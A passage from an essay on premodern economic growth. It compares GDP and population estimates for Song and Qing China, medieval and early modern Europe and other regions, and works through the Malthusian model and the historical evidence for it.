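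Farming is no better documented. Andrew Watson argued in *The Arab Agricultural Revolution and Its Diffusion* (1974) that the Islamic conquests spread sugar cane, cotton, rice and other crops westward, and that farmers could grow many of them in summer on fields that had previously lain empty. Michael Decker replied in *Plants and Progress* (2009) that farmers in the region knew several of Watson's most important crops before Islam. Robert McCormick Adams mapped abandoned settlements and canals near Baghdad for *Land Behind Baghdad* (1965) and found that settlement on the Diyala plain had been most extensive before the Arab conquest. Baghdad's rapid growth may therefore reflect people and taxes moving to a new capital more than growth in Iraq as a whole.

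The end date depends on the region. Civil war and revolt had badly damaged Iraq by the late ninth century, but Egypt prospered under the Fatimids, a rival dynasty that conquered it in 969.

### Song China, about 960 to 1120

The Song dynasty reunited most of China by 979 and ruled the north until invaders took it in 1127. In 1012 the government distributed a quick-ripening rice from Champa, in modern Vietnam, which could grow on drier land and in some places allowed a second crop. Merchants in Sichuan began to pay each other with paper notes, and in the 1020s the state took over issuing them. The economist Morgan Kelly attributed the Song economic boom to Smithian growth, meaning gains from trade and specialisation, after a network of waterways joined regional markets into a national one. Temin explains Roman prosperity in a similar way.

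The Song dynasty is famous among economic historians for its iron industry. In work published from 1962 onward, Robert Hartwell estimated that China was producing about 125,000 tons a year by 1078, and that output per head had risen sixfold since the early ninth century. Europe as a whole produced little more than that in 1700. But Hartwell had no record of total production, so he scaled up the government's iron receipts of only about 3,500 tons. The Japanese historian Yoshida Mitsukuni put total output at 35,000 to 40,000 tons. Donald Wagner, a historian of Chinese metallurgy, later argued that the receipts combined taxes, quotas and purchases that varied by district, so no single multiplier can convert them into production. The industry was large, but its growth rate is unknown.

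Even a large error in Hartwell's iron tonnage would hardly change the estimates of Chinese GDP. In *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021) start from the structure of the economy in 1840 and project each sector backwards. In *China's GDP*, Solar (2021) traced the original version of these estimates to their underlying data and found that iron output accounted for 0.45% of the total. More than 92% came from population and grain output, which is the cultivated area multiplied by the yield of rice and wheat.

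In the following figures from Broadberry and colleagues, 1840 equals 100.

| Year | Total output | Population | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 138.3 |
| 1020 | 20.4 | 12.0 | 169.6 |
| 1120 | 37.0 | 30.3 | 122.1 |
| 1400 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 127.6 |
| 1500 | 37.4 | 28.4 | 131.8 |
| 1700 | 57.6 | 33.5 | 171.9 |
| 1780 | 84.5 | 74.3 | 113.7 |

China's total output nearly tripled between 980 and 1120, growing by almost 0.8% a year. Income per head grew by about 0.5% a year until 1020 and then fell for a century, ending below its starting point. Only the first forty years therefore count as an efflorescence. Population grew by almost 0.9% a year over the whole period, faster than Britain's between 1700 and 1820. Part of that increase may reflect better counting, as a new dynasty gradually registered households that earlier officials had missed.

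The rise to 1020 comes almost entirely from farming. Agricultural output grew by 72% in forty years while population grew by a third. Industrial output only kept pace with population, but most of it is inferred from population and salt production, so an iron or textile boom could have happened without appearing in the figures. Towns hardly affect the figures either. Broadberry and colleagues originally used urban shares of only 5% to 7%, with the peak under the early Qing. Solar cites newer estimates of 7% to 12% that generally fall from the Song to the Qing.

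Solar tried the same shortcut on England, using only population, farmland and wheat yields. It showed English income per head barely changing over six centuries, whereas the full national accounts show it tripling. The method could therefore miss growth in China too. Broadberry and colleagues reply that England's economy was changing its structure and trading widely, while China in the mid-nineteenth century was still poor and agricultural. That is a reasonable defence of the long-run comparison, since China plainly did not triple its income by 1840, but it does not rule out a Song boom in industry and trade that later disappeared.

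Solar also found an error in the original estimates, in which government made up more than 35% of GDP in the early fifteenth century. Broadberry and colleagues corrected it, which lowered their estimates of income per head by an average of 13.8% under the Ming dynasty but only 2.6% under the Song. The correction made the Song peak stand out more, because the early Ming had previously appeared about as rich.

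Deng and O'Brien (2016), in *China's GDP Per Capita from the Han Dynasty to Communist Times*, reject attempts to estimate Chinese GDP per head over these centuries. They mainly criticise Maddison, who put Chinese income per head at $450 in AD 1 and at a constant $600 from 1300 to 1850. They argue that converting medieval incomes into 1990 dollars makes no sense, because the exchange rate depends on what people bought and what it cost in 1990. To show how much the comparison depends on the unit, they convert Maddison's figures into calories of rice and wheat, which makes China appear better off than Europe until the mid-nineteenth century. They consider this result as implausible as Maddison's.

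This objection weakens comparisons between China and Europe more than estimates of change within China, which don't require conversion into dollars. Deng and O'Brien's other objection, that the raw data are poor, applies to both. For example, published estimates of China's population in 1600 range from 56 to 160 million. The early Song rise in income requires farm output to have grown much faster than population within forty years, and the data on both are too weak to be certain how large the rise was.

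China's total output stopped growing soon after 1100. By 1400, after the Jurchen and Mongol conquests, it was 40% below its 1120 level, and it did not return to that level until around 1500.

### High Qing China, about 1680 to 1780

The Qing dynasty conquered China in the mid-seventeenth century amid famine and war. A long peace followed under its rule, and the population rose from 138 million in 1700 to about 305 million in 1780. According to revised estimates by Broadberry and colleagues, total output grew by about 0.5% a year between 1690 and 1780, but population grew by more than 0.8% a year, so income per head fell by 28% over the period. Output kept growing after 1780, though more slowly.

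Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, nevertheless counted Qing China as an efflorescence. Kenneth Pomeranz, another historian of the "California School", took a similarly favourable view in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He compared food, cloth and life expectancy in the Yangzi delta and north-western Europe, and concluded that the two regions were about equally prosperous until late in the eighteenth century. This does not by itself show that the delta was growing richer, since it could have matched Holland in 1750 even if its people had been better off in 1700.

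The size of the fall in income per person depends on how many people China had in 1700. Broadberry and colleagues estimate this by projecting backwards from 1750 at a growth rate of 1.27% a year. That rate is steep, so it gives a low population in 1700 and a high income per person. Solar points out that most other recent estimates of the 1700 population are higher. If the demographer Cao Shuji's estimate is used instead, there is no peak around 1700, and income per person is about the same as in 1620. It then falls by about 16% between 1700 and 1780, compared with 34% using the original population figures.

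The history of the period gives some reason to doubt the peak. The government banned maritime trade from 1661 to 1683, and historians describe the decades after 1660 as a depression. With fewer people to work the fields, farmers probably also cultivated them less intensively. Broadberry and colleagues replied that their population figures around 1700 were no lower than those of Shi Zhihong, a specialist in Qing agriculture. In a later paper, *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, Solar complained that they had dismissed most of his concerns, particularly about population.

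The decline in income per head for China as a whole is fairly secure, although its size is uncertain. Counting only grain could miss income gains from the spread of more valuable crops such as cotton. But Broadberry and colleagues point to a separate study by Xu Yi and colleagues, which included cash crops and found that income per head moved almost exactly as in the Broadberry series.

The evidence on the delta has also become less favourable to Pomeranz. Broadberry and colleagues assume that China's leading region was always 75% richer than the national average, which puts it close to the Netherlands in 1700 but at only about 55% of the British level in 1800. Newer benchmarks described on VoxChina, a site that presents research on the Chinese economy, are consistent with this timing. They show the leading region's income falling after 1700 as population grew. Even Goldstone (2015) acknowledged,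 in the review *Great Divergence and Great Convergence in a Global Perspective*, that research on wages and output had cast doubt on the idea that China's most advanced regions matched Europe's as late as 1800.

Between the two Chinese peaks, total output nearly tripled but income per head hardly changed. It was 169.6 in 1020 and 171.9 in 1700, though the later figure may be too high.

### The evidence compared

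The grades in this table are rough judgements of how well the evidence supports the growth rate, not the direction of change, which is much clearer in most of these cases.

| Case | What grew | Best estimate of the rate | When growth stopped | Evidence for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, 800–300 BC | Population and consumption per head | Consumption per head 0.07% to 0.15% a year; population about 0.5% | Third century BC in core Greece, later in Anatolia | Weak, though many proxies agree on the direction |
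| Rome, 200 BC–AD 150 | Trade and mining; probably income per head | Income per head 0.07% to 0.08% a year | Between the reign of Augustus and the 160s | Weak for income, good for silver and lead |
| Abbasid lands, 750–1000 | Probably population and total output; wages were already high | No reliable estimate | Late ninth century in Iraq, later in Egypt | Very weak |
| Song China, 960–1120 | Population and total output; income per head only until about 1020 | Total output 0.8% a year; income per head 0.5% a year to 1020, then falling | About 1020 for income per head, soon after 1100 for total output | Fair for total output, weak for income per head |
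| High Qing China, 1680–1780 | Population and total output | Total output 0.5% a year; income per head falling | Total output slowed after 1780 but did not stop | Fair; the population in 1700 is the main uncertainty |

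## What happened in Europe between 1000 and 1800?

European manors, hospitals, cathedral workshops and tax offices left better records than Rome or Song China did. Economic historians can use them to estimate annual income per head in several countries from about 1300. For the period between 1000 and 1300, they know more about population than income.

### How historians estimate past GDP

The output method adds up what people produced. Fouquet and Broadberry (2015), in *Seven centuries of European economic growth and decline*, describe how it works for England. Medieval estate managers recorded the crops and animals on their lords' land, using a common template. Inventories of dead farmers' goods are available from the mid-sixteenth century, and farmers' account books from 1720. Historians multiply the acreage of each crop by its yield, and the number of animals by what each one produced.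 For industry they use customs records of cloth exports, lists of working iron furnaces and taxes on tin. They combine the sectors by projecting the structure of the economy in 1841 backwards, revising the weights about every fifty years. Dividing by population gives income per head.

Even the English figures have gaps. The medieval accounts cover only the lords' own land, although peasants farmed much of the country. Researchers estimate the population before 1541 from the number of tenants on a sample of manors. They also assume that housing and domestic service grew in step with population, so the figures cannot show any gain per head in these sectors. Holland has output figures from 1510, but its earlier accounts depend on indirect evidence, which their compilers, van Zanden and van Leeuwen, consider far less reliable.

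For Italy, Spain and France, historians mostly use the demand method, which estimates how much food people could afford and treats that as a measure of farm output. The newest Italian series comes from Federico, Nuvolari and colleagues (2025), in *Italy’s long-term economic performance*, who collected almost 100,000 wages and prices and estimated income per head from 1328 to 1861. They calculate food consumption as follows:

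food consumption per head = (real wage)^0.5 × (food prices)^−0.6 × (prices of manufactures)^0.1

If real wages rise by 10% and nothing else changes, people consume about 5% more food. Researchers then estimate GDP by dividing farm output by farming's share of the economy, which they infer mainly from the share of people living in towns. Suppose farm output per head rises by 5% while farming's share of the economy falls from 60% to 55%. GDP per head then rises by about 15%, and nearly two-thirds of that increase comes from the urban figures.

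Both steps can introduce errors. The method uses wages to represent all income, so it can miss growth that went to landlords or merchants. Researchers studying Spain add land rents with a weight of one quarter, but Italy has no suitable rent data. The method also uses urban population to represent industry and trade, so it can miss villagers who spun and wove, and it can overstate industry and trade in southern Italy and Andalusia, where many towns housed mainly farmworkers. Federico and colleagues exclude southern Italian towns without significant industry and find that income per head in the region fell after the early fifteenth century. David Chilosi and Carlo Ciccarelli, who treat these towns differently and rely heavily on urban shares, find that it rose by 63% between 1400 and 1861.

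Spanish tithe records provide a check on the demand method. The Church collected a tithe, nominally a tenth of the harvest, and *Growth Recurring in Preindustrial Spain* (Prados de la Escosura, Álvarez-Nogal and Santiago-Caballero, 2020) uses its records to reconstruct farm output from 1402 to 1818. From the mid-fifteenth century, output per head on this measure follows roughly the same course as the estimates from wages and rents. Before the 1440s, the tithes give lower figures. The match is encouraging, but it tests only the farming half of the method, because both versions use towns to represent the rest of the economy.

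### Why wages and GDP disagree

Daily wages don't reflect changes in how many days people work. If a labourer's real daily wage stays the same but he works 300 days a year instead of 250, he earns 20% more a year. Real wages in England diverged from GDP per head between 1700 and 1820, partly because people worked longer. Fouquet and Broadberry cite work by Luis Angeles that gives rising inequality and the rising relative price of food as two further reasons. When a bigger share of income goes to landlords and employers, GDP per head can rise without wages rising.

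Records of days worked are scarce. Federico and colleagues found 183 observations for Italy, all from building sites, including the cathedrals of Florence and Siena. When they recalculated their income series assuming that Italians always worked 250 days a year, the result typically differed from their main series by about 5%, so the long-term trends do not depend much on how days worked are estimated. But most Italians worked on the land, and builders' calendars may be a poor guide to how often peasants worked.

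### The expansion before 1300

Goldstone counts medieval Europe as an efflorescence, and its population certainly grew. In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), Broadberry, Bruce Campbell and their co-authors estimate that England had 1.7 million people in 1086 and about 4.75 million in 1290. The population therefore grew by 0.5% a year for two centuries, about as fast as Ober thinks the ancient Greek population did. Farmers cleared forests and drained marshes. Old towns expanded, and lords founded hundreds of new ones. Merchants from Venice, Genoa and Florence built up trade with the eastern Mediterranean and northern Europe, and developed partnerships, bills of exchange and banks to finance it. Historians call this expansion of trade and finance the Commercial Revolution.

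Income per head is much harder to establish, because the yearly series begin in the 1270s at the earliest, when the expansion was nearly over. Broadberry's long-run comparisons include an estimate for 1086, based on Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England. That estimate is almost the same as his figure for 1300. If both are right, total output in England nearly tripled while the average person became no richer.

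Northern Italy probably became richer. Federico and colleagues put income per head in central and northern Italy at $1,407 around 1350, in 1990 dollars, compared with $960 in France, $932 in Spain, $880 in England and $790 in the Netherlands. A lead of 60% over England must have taken time to build. We don't know how much of it dates from the Commercial Revolution, because no income series goes back far enough and the plague had already begun to raise Italian incomes by 1350.

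By 1300 much of north-western Europe was crowded. Many English families held only a few acres and needed wages to survive, so a bad harvest cut both their food and their earnings. Heavy rain ruined crops across northern Europe from 1315 to 1317, and disease then killed large numbers of cattle. England's population fell from about 4.7 million in 1315 to 4.1 million in 1325, but had recovered by 1348. Spain had far more land per person, and its income per head was still growing, by 0.41% a year between 1277 and 1341 in the revised series by Prados de la Escosura and colleagues.

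### After the Black Death

The plague reached Europe in 1347 and had crossed most of the continent by 1351. England's population fell from 4.8 million to 2.6 million in three years, and income per head rose by about 25% over the next two decades, so total output fell by about a third. Income per head rose more in central and northern Italy, by about 40% in twenty years. In both places it rose after 1348, because so many people had died. DeLong's world figures also show a rise in the fourteenth century, but they put much of it before 1340.

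The Italian gain lasted about eighty years. Federico and colleagues find that after the initial jump, income per head stayed slightly below its peak for some sixty years, while further outbreaks kept population falling. Population then recovered and incomes declined. When they fit a steady trend to each period, income per head in central and northern Italy rises by 15% between 1328 and 1410 and falls by 14% over the following century, which cancels the gain almost exactly. The fitted rise is smaller than the 40% jump because it begins twenty years before the plague and spreads the increase over eight decades. The fitted rise is also not statistically significant, so the sudden jump is better evidence of a gain.

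In England the gain lasted much longer, at least as measured by output. The population kept shrinking, to about 1.9 million in 1450, then grew again and passed 5 million by 1650. Yet income per head in the national accounts was roughly the same in 1650 as in 1400. But in Clark's series, as in most others, labourers' real daily wages peaked in the fifteenth century and had lost much of the gain by 1600.

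Longer working years can explain part of this conflict. If people worked more days to make up for falling daily wages, annual output per head could hold steady, but they would have less free time. Growing inequality would also hold up the average while labourers' wages fell. The English accounts may therefore be right about income per head and still make the period after 1450 look better than it was for a labourer.

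In Spain, by contrast, the plague lowered incomes. According to Prados de la Escosura and colleagues, income per head fell by about a third between 1341 and 1374. They describe Spain as a frontier economy, in which Christian kingdoms had conquered more land than their people could farm intensively. The deaths therefore did little to relieve crowding, and they damaged the towns and trade networks that had made a thinly populated country fairly prosperous.

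The Spanish data for these decades are poor. Population figures before 1520 are interpolated between estimates for 1340, 1420 and 1530, so the plague appears as a gentle decline over eighty years. Estimates of the urban population in 1340 and 1420 are highly conjectural, as their compilers acknowledge. But tithes also point to low farm output per head in the early fifteenth century, which makes a large Spanish gain from the plague unlikely.

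### Italy's long decline

Malanima (2011), in *The long decline of a leading economy*, produced the first annual series for central and northern Italy, in which income per head trends downward from the Renaissance until modern growth began in the 1880s. Malanima (2018), in *Italy in the Renaissance*, dates the region's time as a leading European economy to between 1350 and 1550. Much of the great art of the period therefore dates from decades when average income was falling. The historians Robert Lopez and Harry Miskimin had argued in 1962 that the Renaissance was a time of economic depression. Carlo Cipolla replied that their evidence was too fragmentary.

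The newer series by Federico and colleagues matches Lopez and Miskimin's account of the fifteenth century but shows a much milder decline afterwards. Malanima had used wages and prices from Florence until 1605 and from Milan after that. Federico and colleagues used data from seven regions of the centre and north, and found that income per head there was roughly stable from about 1510 to 1690, with a slight rise. When they looked only at Tuscany and Lombardy, their results were much closer to Malanima's, so part of the difference comes from treating two rich cities as typical of the whole centre and north.

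From 1328 to 1861, trend income per head fell by 9% in the centre and north of Italy and by 20% in the south, which are small changes for five centuries. Italy lost its lead mainly because other countries passed it. The Netherlands did so around the middle of the sixteenth century, England near the end of the seventeenth, and France and Germany only in the first half of the nineteenth. However, Italian income per head fell sharply between the 1720s and 1800, while the population was growing beyond its level before the Black Death.

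Chilosi and Ciccarelli find even less change. In their estimates for the whole of Italy, income per head stays within a range of about 10% between 1400 and 1800. However, their figures depend on the share of people living in towns, which changed little. Their estimates are also lowest in 1400, when plague survivors earned unusually high wages, so they probably miss real changes in income.

### Spain's rise and fall

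Spain recovered from the plague and then grew for a long time. *The rise and fall of Spain (1270-1850)* (Álvarez-Nogal and Prados de la Escosura, 2012) divided Spain's history into a frontier economy with relatively high wages, which lasted until the 1590s, and a poorer, more crowded and more agricultural economy after that. The revised series has the same two periods, but the fall is steeper and starts in the 1570s instead of the late 1590s. The table converts the revised series' yearly growth rates into total changes.

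| Period | Population | Income per head | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1277–1341 | +5% | +30% | +35% |
| 1341–1374 | −5% | −34% | −37% |
| 1374–1572 | +46% | +43% | +108% |
| 1572–1647 | +5% | −40% | −37% |
| 1647–1814 | +57% | +47% | +130% |

Between 1374 and 1572, population and income per head both rose, as Goldstone requires of an efflorescence. The growth lasted almost two hundred years, much longer than his limit of two or three generations. But income per head started near its lowest level after the plague, so its growth was only a recovery, and in 1572 it was still about 5% below its 1341 peak. Total output, however, was about a third higher than in 1341.

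The decline after 1572 is better documented. Farm output per head, measured from tithes, fell by about a third between the late 1570s and the 1640s. Excluding farmworkers, the share of Spaniards living in towns also fell, from 14.6% in 1591 to 8.7% in 1646. This second fall is less certain, because the 1646 figure extends data from the Kingdom of Castile to the rest of Spain, and a widely used older database has the urban share staying near 20%. There are also no estimates between 1591 and 1646, so the urban figures don't show when the fall happened. The tithes are enough to establish that there was a severe decline, though its exact size depends on the urban figures.

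Growth in Spain resumed around 1650, with population and income again rising together. It started from such a low level that Spain did not surpass its earlier peaks until the early nineteenth century. In a summary on the economics site VoxEU, Prados de la Escosura and colleagues date the start of sustained growth to the same period.

### Holland from 1347 to 1807

*Persistent but Not Consistent*, van Zanden and van Leeuwen's 2012 study of Holland's national income, found that income per head rose by 70% between 1505 and 1595, as Dutch trade expanded and workers moved from farming into more valuable activities. Most of the rise came after 1540, while population was also growing fast. Holland's output accounts begin in 1510, so the evidence for this episode is much better than for any episode in medieval Spain or Italy.

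Holland's population kept rising long after income per head had levelled off. Jan de Vries and Ad van der Woude, in *The First Modern Economy* (1997), estimate that Holland had about 275,000 people in 1514, 672,000 in 1622 and 883,000 around 1680. The population then fell to 783,000 by 1750 and was the same in 1795. Holland therefore stayed rich over the eighteenth century, although its population did not grow and its income grew little.

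The Dutch economy stagnated but did not collapse as Spain's had. Even in the early nineteenth century, when Holland was under French domination and its economy was in crisis, income per head was about 75% higher than in 1505. If Holland had kept growing at its sixteenth-century rate of about 0.6% a year for another two centuries, income per head would have more than tripled.

### Growth and decline in six countries

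Results like these led Fouquet and Broadberry to reject the idea that preindustrial Europe was stagnant. They combined the annual series for England (Great Britain after 1700), Holland, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Portugal, and identified four major growth episodes before 1800. Income per head rose by 40% in Italy between 1350 and 1420, by 70% in sixteenth-century Holland, by 41% in Sweden between 1600 and 1650, and by more than 50% in England between 1650 and 1700. They measured each rise from the average of the decade before the episode to the average of the decade after it, so that unusually good or bad years would not distort the result.

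The article's growth rates of 0.8% a year for Italy and 1.3% for Holland are too high for these increases. Italy's 40% rise over seventy years is about 0.5% a year, and Holland's 70% rise over ninety years is about 0.6%.

Declines could be just as large. Italy had three declines of around 20% each. Portugal lost about 40% of its income per head in the first half of the sixteenth century, though it recovered part of the loss within two decades. Sweden lost almost 30% in three decades in the early eighteenth century.

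Fouquet and Broadberry made a more systematic comparison by counting phases of growth and decline. They defined a growth phase as four consecutive years in which income per head rose by at least 1.5% a year, and a decline as three consecutive years in which it fell by at least 1.5% a year.

| Century | Share of years in growth phases | Share of years in declines | Number of growth phases | Number of declines |
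|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteenth | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1 | 2 |
| Fifteenth | 1.0% | 8.0% | 1 | 10 |
| Sixteenth | 2.3% | 8.7% | 3 | 14 |
| Seventeenth | 1.3% | 4.3% | 2 | 9 |
| Eighteenth | 1.3% | 5.8% | 2 | 12 |
| Nineteenth | 5.3% | 2.0% | 8 | 4 |
| Twentieth | 40.0% | 3.2% | 38 | 4 |

Before 1800, the six countries together had nine growth phases and 47 declines. The nineteenth century was the first in which growth phases took up more years than declines. Growth phases were about four times as common as in the eighteenth century, and declines about a third as common, but still only one year in twenty was part of a growth phase. The great increase came in the twentieth century. Broadberry has since used this distinction between growing and shrinking to develop a general account of economic development.

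The count is a poor measure of long, slow episodes. Holland's income could grow by 0.6% a year for ninety years without a qualifying run, because one bad harvest can interrupt a run. Harvests mattered less as farming's share of the economy shrank, so some of the change after 1800 reflects steadier output rather than faster growth. Errors in the older estimates add more fluctuations. The fourteenth-century row rests on especially little data because the series for Sweden and Portugal begin in the sixteenth century. The contrast between the twentieth century and all earlier ones is too large for these problems to explain, but the differences among the centuries before 1800 may mean little.

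Europe's growth also moved from place to place. In 1500, income per head in the average economy of a slightly larger group of countries was 75% of that in Italy, the leader. By 1600 Holland had taken the lead, and the average was 42% of the Dutch level. It rose to 61% by 1700, as Holland stagnated and England caught up. In the series available in 2015, no two of the six countries had a major growth phase at the same time before the eighteenth century. The revised Spanish figures fit that pattern less well, because income per head in Spain rose by about 16% between 1517 and 1572, when Holland was also growing.

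### Estimates from biographies

The Maddison Project's database has GDP estimates for the 1300s for only five countries. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (Koch, Stojkoski and Hidalgo, 2024) tries to fill the gaps using biographical data on famous people. Rich places attract talented people and make it easier for them to become known, so the presence of Michelangelo and Botticelli in Tuscany is indirect evidence that it was prosperous. The biographical data cover 562,962 people with Wikipedia pages in at least two languages.

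For each place and date, the researchers counted, by occupation, how many of these people from the preceding 150 years were born there, died there, moved in or left. They then trained an elastic net, a type of regression that discards weak predictors, to match known incomes. They let the predictors vary between five periods, since attracting painters might indicate wealth in 1500 but not in 1900.

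The model explained 90% of the variation in income per head in data held out from training, with an average error of about 23%. Its estimates also correlate with other evidence not used in training, including urbanisation, eighteenth-century body heights and medieval church building. They reproduce the shift of prosperity from southern to north-western Europe between 1300 and 1800, much of which Koch and colleagues link to Atlantic trade.

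This is weaker support for the national accounts than it appears, because the model was trained on the Maddison Project's figures, which include Malanima's series for Italy. It would therefore tend to reproduce a mistaken Italian decline as well as a real one. An error of 23% is also about as large as each of Italy's three declines and nearly as large as England's gain after the plague. The estimates are more useful for comparing regions that have no accounts than for dating an episode.

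The agreement between tithes and wages in Spain is better evidence because the two records have different origins. Federico and colleagues also confirm the accepted dates at which the Netherlands and England overtook Italy, using data from many more towns than Malanima had. But they take their figures for the other countries from existing accounts, so their work is a new test of only the Italian side.

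### Which gains lasted?

The table uses income per head, and "level gain" means that most of the increase lasted at least a century. Portugal's episode comes from the comparison by Federico and colleagues.

| Episode | Rise in income per head | What followed | Level gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1277–1341 | 30% | Fell by a third by 1374 | No |
| Central and northern Italy after 1348 | About 40% | Lost by about 1500 | No |
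| England after 1348 | About 25% in twenty years | Still there in 1650 | Yes, but wages fell back |
| Spain, 1374–1572 | 43% | Fell by 40% by 1647 | No |
| Holland, 1505–1595 | 70% | Slightly higher around 1800 | Yes |
| Sweden, 1600–1650 | 41% | Fell by almost 30% in the early 1700s | Probably not |
| England, 1650–1700 | More than 50% | Growth continued | Yes |
| Portugal, about 1700–1750 | 35–40% | Returned to its seventeenth-century level | No |

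All three gains that lasted were in England or Holland, which fits Broadberry's view that these two countries were exceptions to a general pattern of reversals. England and Holland also have the best output records, so their contrast with other countries might partly reflect the estimation methods. But the Spanish tithes are direct evidence of output and show a deep reversal, which suggests the contrast is mostly real.

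England's second rise is the only one of the eight that led into modern growth. It did not begin as an efflorescence in Goldstone's sense, because population stagnated between 1650 and 1700. Population and income per head grew together in Britain only after 1700, and they continued to do so.

Total output held up much better than income per head, even in countries that lost their gains. Spain's total output was about 4.4 times as large in 1850 as in 1277, but its population was about 3.5 times as large, so income per head was only about a quarter higher.

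## Did population growth use up the gains?

Over the centuries, total output in China and Spain grew far more than income per head. The usual explanation, following Malthus, is that population growth absorbed the gains. That could have ended most of the growth episodes if it happened within a generation or two, but if it took several centuries, many of them must have ended for some other reason.

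### The Malthusian model

The model needs only two equations. The first gives income per head, y:

y = A(T/L)^a

A is technology, meaning everything that affects how much people can produce from a given amount of land and labour. T is land, L is population, and the exponent a is land's share, between 0 and 1. If population rises by 1% and nothing else changes, income per head falls by about a%, because the extra people have to farm worse plots or crowd onto the existing ones.

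The second equation gives the yearly growth rate of population, n:

n = f(ln y − ln y*)

Here y* is the income at which births equal deaths, so population is constant, and f measures how strongly population growth responds to income. If f is 0.01, an income 10% above y* makes population grow by about 0.1% a year. Births rise with income because better-off people marry earlier and have more children (Malthus's "preventive check" in reverse). Deaths fall because higher income weakens what he called "positive checks", such as disease and extreme poverty. f is the sum of these two responses, which most researchers estimate separately, as Pfister and Fertig (2020) explain in *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*.

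The income y* can be well above bare subsistence. It is higher where people marry late or where disease is common, because births then match deaths only at a higher income.

Suppose that technology improves once and land is fixed. As population grows, income per head falls at a times the rate of population growth. Substituting the second equation for n gives:

yearly change in ln y = −a f (ln y − ln y*)

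The gap between income and y*, measured in logarithms, shrinks by the same fraction every year, as a radioactive substance does. Its half-life is:

half-life = ln 2 / (a f)

If a is 0.5 and f is 0.01, the half-life is 0.693/0.005, or about 139 years. The table shows an economy that starts at y* and then has a 20% improvement in technology.

| Years after the improvement | Income per head | Population | Total output |
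|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20% | 0 | +20% |
| 139 | +10% | +20% | +31% |
| 277 | +5% | +31% | +38% |
| 500 | +1.5% | +40% | +42% |
| Long run | 0 | +44% | +44% |

Population stops growing when income is back at y*. With a = 0.5, this happens when population is 1.2² = 1.44 times as large as before. Total output is then 44% higher too, and it stays there. Population growth slows from 0.18% a year just after the improvement to less than 0.02% a year five centuries later. In the terms used earlier, the economy has a level gain in total output and a complete reversal in income per head.

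### When technology keeps improving

A Malthusian economy can stay above y* for as long as its technology keeps improving. If A grows at a steady rate g, income rises until population growth is just fast enough to cancel the improvement, which happens when:

ln y − ln y* = g / (a f)

With technology growing by 0.1% a year, the right-hand side is 0.001/0.005 = 0.2, which puts income per head about 22% above y*. It stays there indefinitely, while population and total output both grow by 0.2% a year. In the long run, income per head therefore depends on how fast technology is improving, not on the level technology has reached. If the improvement stops, the 22% gain fades with the same half-life of 139 years.

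Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, derive the same result in a model fitted to English data. By their estimates, productivity growth of 3% per decade eventually doubles real wages, and 6% per decade quadruples them. They argue that this reconciles the Malthusian model with Goldstone's efflorescences, which critics had used as evidence against it. Modest progress over a few centuries can hold wages far above their old level, and when progress falters, wages take centuries to fall back.

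Ancient Greece fits the first half of that story fairly well. On Ober's estimates, consumption per head doubled between 800 and 300 BC while population rose tenfold. If a is 0.5 and the Greeks gained no new land, technology would have had to improve more than sixfold. But if resettlement and colonies gave them ten times as much land, technology only had to double, growing 0.14% a year. The population growth is also roughly what the second equation predicts. If income started at y* and doubled over the period, an f of 0.01 gives average population growth of about 0.35% a year, compared with 0.5% in Ober's figures.

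### Did better technology make countries richer or more crowded?

The model also implies that countries with better land or technology should end up with denser populations but not higher incomes. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Their main measure of technology was the number of years since a country's inhabitants took up farming. Countries that started earlier tended to have more advanced writing, transport and metalworking in the years 1 and 1000. For those two years, Ashraf and Galor also ran the test with a direct index of technology instead and got similar results.

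The table gives the estimated effects for the countries with income data. Each number is the percentage change in density or income associated with a 1% longer history of farming or 1% more productive land, after allowing for latitude, continent and access to water.

| Year | Countries | Longer farming: density | Longer farming: income | Better land: density | Better land: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
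| 1 | 29 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

All the effects on density are statistically significant, but none of the effects on income are. The density result also holds in a much larger sample of 147 countries in 1500. Something else might have caused both early farming and dense settlement, so Ashraf and Galor predicted when farming began from the number of local wild plant and animal species that people could domesticate. Using these predictions made the estimated effect on density stronger. In another test, countries whose technology had advanced more between 1000 BC and AD 1 had more population growth over the next thousand years, but their incomes were little affected.

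The evidence on income is much weaker than the evidence on density. The income data for 1500 cover only 31 countries, so the margin of error is wide. Based on these data, a country that had farmed for twice as long as another could have been anywhere from about 8% poorer to 35% richer.

The incomes come from Maddison, who put China's income at a constant $600 for more than five centuries. If he assigned similarly low figures wherever he lacked evidence, the regressions would find no effect on income even if there had been one. To address this, Ashraf and Galor cite Maddison's denial that he had built a Malthusian view into his figures, and they repeated the test with more weight on countries with more frequent income data. The results were similar, except that in the year 1000 countries with a longer history of farming had slightly higher incomes, a result significant only at the weakest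 conventional level. DeLong's estimates of world income cannot settle the question, because he inferred them from population growth by assuming that Malthus was right.

The population figures are doubtful too. Ashraf and Galor took them from McEvedy and Jones, who, according to the Yale economic historian Timothy Guinnane, often guessed a country's population from their view of its economy. If McEvedy and Jones gave larger populations to countries they considered advanced, technology would appear to raise density more than it did. Such guesses can hardly explain the whole pattern, though, because the old farming regions of Egypt and China were clearly far more crowded than places where people had only recently begun to farm.

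Even with perfect data, this test could not show how long population takes to absorb a gain, because most of the countries had been farming for thousands of years, long enough for even a very slow response to finish. In Ashraf and Galor's model, the number of surviving children is proportional to income, so if a = 0.5, any gain in income halves in one generation. Estimates from England suggest a much slower response.

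### How strong was the response?

England has long records of both wages and population, which Bouscasse and colleagues plotted against each other by decade from 1250. Population halved between 1300 and 1450, after repeated plagues, and real wages rose. Population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This is good evidence for the first equation. If technology had improved much between 1300 and 1630, the same population would have earned more in 1630.

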